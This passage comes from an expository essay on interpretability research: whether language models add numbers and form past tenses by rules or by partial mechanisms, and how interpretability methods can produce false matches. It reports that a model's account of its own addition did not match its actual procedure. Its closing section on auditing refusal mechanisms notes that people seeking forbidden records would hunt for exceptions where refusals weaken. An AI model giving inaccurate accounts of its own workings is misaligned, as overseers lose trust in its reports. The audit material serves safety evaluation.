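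It is less certain how much of the model's behaviour the graphs capture. In a test on varied text that excluded the easiest predictions, a smaller model's replacement network predicted the same next token as the model itself only half the time. But Ameisen and colleagues found the same kinds of features and connections across addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99, so the mechanism isn't peculiar to 36 + 59.

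Anthropic researchers also found the feature for 6 and 9 active outside arithmetic problems. It helps the model predict the year of a journal's 36th volume when the first appeared in 1960, since 1959 + 36 is 1995. The feature is narrow because it covers only one combination of digits, but it generalizes across very different contexts. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn at school, so its explanation is poor evidence of the procedure it used.

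### A shared code and partial operations

The heuristics and the helix may be two descriptions of much the same mechanism. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms, but it could also be responding to a position on the circle for 10. Ameisen and colleagues found features that resemble both descriptions. Some important features, such as those for sums that begin with 9, don't fit the circles, so the helix can't be the whole explanation.

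When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix from GPT-J's activity for a number, addition suffered about as much as when they removed all of that activity. The helix therefore seems to represent numbers in general, as a variable should. In the other study, switching off one type of heuristic mainly affected the problems that matched it. A language model could thus represent all numbers in the same way but add them using many operations, each covering only some cases.

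High accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned a single rule. Llama3.1-8B gets 98% of two-digit additions right, and a collection of partial mechanisms seems able to produce that result. Finding partial mechanisms is not evidence against a single rule either, since the neurons in He and colleagues' network produced exact answers together even though each was unreliable on its own. A better test is whether the parts combine in the same way for every problem, as they do in that network.

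People also mix the two approaches. The method taught in schools combines memorised sums, such as 6 + 9 = 15, with a carrying procedure that works for numbers of any length. The studies of language models mostly tested short numbers that the models read as single tokens, and the models had to answer immediately. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. The models studied are also much less capable than current ones, which often write out their working. A model that does this could follow the school procedure in its written steps while using lookup features for each pair of digits. As of April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still described a unified explanation of language-model arithmetic as an open problem.

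## Whether interpretability should look for rules

Language models seem to add numbers by combining partial operations, even though addition has a single correct rule. A researcher who expects a rule may therefore overlook how a model works, or find a rule that the model doesn't use. But finding a rule that the model does use would be useful, because it would let researchers predict what the model does in cases that nobody has tested.

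### What a correct rule makes possible

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The child sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether they show the same relation, meaning that the pictures are identical in both pairs or different in both. The child can do this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the two results. A child who follows this procedure, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should succeed with arrows at the first attempt. A list of the pictures the child has already judged correctly would not support any prediction about arrows.

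A rule is also easy to check, because it treats every case alike and one clear failure counts against it. Someone who says a model relies on similarity can explain away many failures by choosing a different measure of similarity. A rule also lets researchers change a whole class of cases at once. In Smolensky's encoding, one change of sign swaps the subject and object of every sentence. In a network with a separate unit for each noun, researchers would have to change every unit to change the plural ending.

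Some evidence suggests that knowing a model's mechanisms helps predict its behaviour. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether language models would answer correctly on tasks such as manipulating symbols and recalling facts. One method checks whether the model's activity contains the variables a mechanism needs, and another uses the values of those variables. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both methods predicted better than methods using features chosen without regard to what they cause. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether a price lies between two amounts, when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The results support looking for causes inside a model, but those causes don't have to be rules.

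### The argument that language has no rules

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that many tests of language models are designed to detect rules, which human language doesn't have. They define a rule as a general pattern that contains only variables and ignores context, similarity and frequency. Such rules allow sentences that speakers avoid, like "Explain him the problem". They also give the wrong meanings for phrases like "green tea", which is more yellow than green, and "green card", which leads to citizenship. Someone who learns the invented verb "dax" may not understand "dax twice", because the phrase could have a special meaning, just as "think twice" means to hesitate.

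They propose hundreds of thousands of constructions instead of rules, with many different kinds of restrictions on what can fill their slots. A slot can also change the meaning of what fills it. In "three rest stops ago", "rest stops" becomes a measure of time. If language works like this, a researcher who looks inside a model for one rule that combines adjectives with nouns will find at most part of the mechanism.

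However, Weissweiler and colleagues accept that some constructions may be rule-like, as a limiting case, and the regular past tense could be one of them. They also define rules narrowly, whereas Albright and Hayes's program has many rules of varying reliability, and Jackendoff's schemas respond to frequency but still contain variables. So the argument counts more against expecting a few general rules than against looking for variables. It also rests mainly on how people use and judge language, and a model could produce the same behaviour in several ways.

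### Curves instead of separate features

Other researchers doubt that a model's representations divide into discrete parts. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes many representations as continuous curved shapes. For its opening post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, researchers trained a small model to predict the next image of a car driving in a valley. The model's activity for different positions of the car formed a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other. Moving the activity along this curve made the car in the predicted image move smoothly over the hills, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images or made the car jump to another place.

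The same post describes a curve of words in a language model, ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The curve runs from "door" near one end, through "car", to "wire" at the other end. A sparse autoencoder broke it into 23 features. One was labelled "Words beginning with 'Hor'", and another was labelled as the names of parties in legal opinions. Someone who read only the labels might conclude that the model had a collection of unrelated special cases, when it had a single graded scale of sound.

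Curves are compatible with rules, though. The small network that learned modular addition placed numbers on circles and applied the same operation to every pair. Goodfire reports a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that also works on circular representations of numbers. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire compares such shapes to data structures and adds that researchers still need to find the operations that use them. The geometry work is a good reason not to assume that every feature is a separate item, but it doesn't establish whether the operations are rules.

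### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Some researchers would set the question of rules aside and use whichever account best predicts or controls a model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes this pragmatic position without fully adopting it. The paper points out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different basic entities but make the same predictions. On the pragmatic view, two incompatible accounts of a network could likewise both be acceptable.

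This is reasonable if the researchers care only about the cases they have tested. In an unfamiliar case, two accounts whose predictions have matched so far may predict different things, and a method of control may stop working. The pragmatist then needs to know which account still applies, and that may depend on how the model works.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues showed how easily incompatible accounts arise. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the "one or the other but not both" problem, which Pater illustrated with black objects and stars. They then tested every circuit they could make by deleting units and connections, and 85 still gave the right answer every time.

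For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its units as logical operations such as "and" and "or". They found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of 536 per circuit. They also started with two candidate procedures and searched for units that matched each step under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. In a wider set of small networks, the median number of readings rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

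Large language models may have fewer alternative explanations than these figures suggest, because they have to use the same units for many tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. But size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, just the last few layers contained 3,209 working circuits.

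A network can have many circuits that all carry out the same rule. In the invented network A, any 501 of the thousand plural units are enough to produce "wugs", which makes an enormous number of possible circuits. The finding that two different procedures both matched a single network perfectly is a more serious problem for rules than the number of circuits.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives in pretrained language models. Yavuz started with an example from Goodfire's essay on neurons. When researchers removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with the hero, Simba, instead of the villain, Scar. Removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

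Yavuz tested different neurons in three smaller models, using similar two-step questions. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied in their activity from a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. This often made the model stop at the intermediate answer, here "Simba", while randomly chosen neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The last column covers only the questions for which copying all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer.

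| Model | Answers that began with the intermediate name | Fewest neurons needed for *The Lion King* | Questions where two subsets with no shared neurons each worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Each subset's effect carried over to rewordings of its question but was much weaker for other questions.

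Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an intervention that affects every case can mislead. In Qwen3-0.6B, switching off 12 neurons weakened the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, and the effect was similar for questions the researcher had not used to choose the neurons. Replacing the neurons' activity with their activity from questions about other countries made almost no difference. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that carried no information about the particular city, so the broad effect of switching them off did not show that they were a general mechanism for recalling capitals.

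### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Geiger and colleagues prefer to compare a network with an algorithm by making the same change in both, a method called causal abstraction. In the task with two pairs of pictures, one of the algorithm's intermediate results is whether the pictures in the second pair are the same. A researcher can replace this result with the one from another problem, work out the algorithm's new answer, and then make the matching change in the network. If the network's answer always matches the algorithm's new answer, the algorithm counts as an abstract description of the network.

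To make the matching change, the researcher needs a mapping from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The network's activity usually still identifies the input, so a complicated enough mapping can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and select activity that produces the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

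Their experiments went further than the proof by including networks that couldn't do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched the models perfectly even when the models' weights were still random, but with a linear mapping, which uses only weighted sums of the activations, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

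Sutter and colleagues also found that these false matches largely failed when the test sentences contained names they hadn't used to fit the mapping. Geiger and colleagues centre their reply on this failure. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense under any mapping, but say the algorithm explains the network's behaviour only if it also helps predict what the network does with new inputs.

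Most interpretability research avoids very flexible mappings and uses linear ones, but these can also produce false matches. Suppose that two numbers in a model's activity matter here. The number *g* is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and nothing later in the model uses it. The number *n* controls the verb, which is plural if *n* is above 0. Both nouns are singular, so *n* is −1 for both. A researcher maps these numbers to two new ones:

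$$u=g,\qquad v=n-2g$$

For "man", *u* is −1 and *v* is 1. The researcher replaces *u* with its value for "woman", 1, and leaves *v* unchanged. Converting back gives *n* = *v* + 2*u* = 3, so the model continues with "the man are". The mapping created this apparent agreement between the verb and the subject's gender.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a mapping of this kind in Pythia-1b, using a method only slightly more flexible than the usual one. They also found a more plausible false match in Llama 3.1 8B, for the "carry the 1" step in addition. Copying the supposed carry from 18 + 11, which has none, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions like this often worked. But when the researchers removed the two directions involved, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence, but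 not proof, that the model doesn't normally use those directions, because models sometimes compensate for a missing part.

These mappings worked on examples held out from the fitting, so success on new examples of the same kind does not rule out a false match. Researchers can also check whether the model needs the part they have found, as they did for the carry, and whether the direction that separates the inputs is the one that changes the output. The two directions were the same for ordinary subject-verb agreement, but they were at right angles in both false matches.

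### Interpretable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each one from examples of text that activated it. A language model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other examples were the ones that activated the feature.

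In many cases, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The descriptions scored close to chance in a control where the same word had a different random embedding each time it occurred. A likely reason is that even a random network responds to the word "cats" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a clear feature for "cats" even though the network has learned nothing about cats.

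The result is weaker for some models. The random copies of the smallest models had relatively low scores, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained networks from random ones. In the trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, whereas most features in the random networks responded to only one or a few. A feature that responds to "cats", "keys" and "children" is therefore better evidence of learned grammar than one that responds only to "cats", regardless of how well a description fits either feature.

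### A test for the English past tense

These results suggest a stricter standard for claiming that a network uses one rule. The network should treat all members of the class equally and extend the pattern to new members. How often each item occurs should have little effect, and a single intervention should change every case. The table applies these four requirements to the regular past tense.

| | Strict rule | Stored schema | Graded pattern |
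|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for -ed in known regular verbs | Equal | Extra support for forms stored whole | Higher for verbs that sound like many other regular verbs |
| New verbs | "Ploamphed" as strong as "plipped" | The same, unless a narrower schema helps "plipped" | "Plipped" stronger |
| Frequency of a verb's own past tense | No effect | Stronger for common forms | Small effect, larger for verbs that resemble irregular ones |
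| Disabling the parts that add -ed | All regular verbs fail and "kept" survives | New and rare verbs fail, while "walked" and "kept" survive | All verbs weaken, new ones most and "kept" slightly |

Researchers could give a model sentences like Ullman's ("Every day they plip. Yesterday they ...") and compare the probabilities of "plipped" and "plip". They should compare odds rather than percentages, because 99% and 99.9% look almost equal, but the odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. They would also have to allow for how the model divides words into tokens. "Walked" may be a single token, while an invented verb needs a separate token for its ending, and this could look like a difference between stored and assembled forms.

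The frequency requirement is the weakest of the four. A model could store common past tenses even if it could also build them by rule, as GPT-J may do with nouns. A model that failed only this requirement would therefore be evidence against a strict rule but not against a schema.

The intervention is the most informative part but is easy to get wrong. If disabling a group of neurons also turns "kept" into "keep", the researchers have probably found a signal for past tense in general, which regular and irregular verbs both need. If the neurons implement a rule, replacing their activity with their activity from other past-tense sentences should make no difference, because a rule treats all verbs alike. But the same would be true of a signal that merely keeps the model working, so the researchers should also try activity from present-tense sentences. This should remove -ed without damaging the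 rest of the sentence.

To guard against false matches, researchers could find the relevant parts of the model using verbs such as "walk" and "look" and test them on verbs that sound quite different. They could repeat the search in a copy of the model with random weights. They could also search for an absurd rule, such as one that adds -ed only if the subject is a woman. If the method finds the absurd rule just as easily, finding the real one is only weak evidence that the model stores it.

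If "plipped" and "ploamphed" both disappeared after the intervention but "walked" remained, that would favour a schema, since the model could still retrieve a stored form but could no longer build a new one. A graded pattern would be more likely if "plipped" weakened less than "ploamphed" and the remaining strength of each depended on how many regular verbs sound similar. If every regular verb failed together, however common, a strict rule would be the best explanation. Pinker's theory allows speakers to store some regular forms, so it could also explain the survival of "walked". The first result would therefore make it hard to distinguish his account of regular verbs from Jackendoff's.

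### What a partial rule is worth in an audit

A model could well pass this test for most verbs and fail it for a few. A linguist would consider a rule that covers 99.9% of verbs a great success, but it might not be enough for someone auditing a model for unacceptable behaviour.

Researchers might find a mechanism that recognises requests for other people's medical records and makes a model refuse them. If it worked for 99.9% of these requests, it would still fail about a thousand times in a million. A test on 1,000 of these requests, chosen at random, would have a 37% chance of missing the problem (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). People who want the records would look for the exceptions, so failures could be much more common in use than in testing.

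Average scores can hide such exceptions. In the network that Wu and colleagues trained to follow chains of variables, an auditor who found only the general procedure would describe most cases correctly but miss the old shortcut.

A partial rule can still make an audit more efficient, because the auditor can use it to work out what the model should do in each case. In Yao and colleagues' model, for example, agreement errors occur when the second noun differs in number from the subject. An auditor who knows this can write thousands of such sentences instead of waiting for errors to turn up at random. Huang and colleagues' approach suggests that an auditor could also check whether the rule's variables are present for each input, and look more closely at inputs where they are not. This would help only if the model uses those variables. If the match were false, like the one for carrying the 1,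 the auditor could approve an input that the model was handling in some other way.

The kind of mechanism also affects which cases an auditor should test. If refusal depends on a rule with a variable, the auditor should concentrate on whether the model detects every kind of request the rule covers. If refusal depends on similarity to training examples, the auditor should move gradually away from familiar wording to find where refusals begin to weaken.
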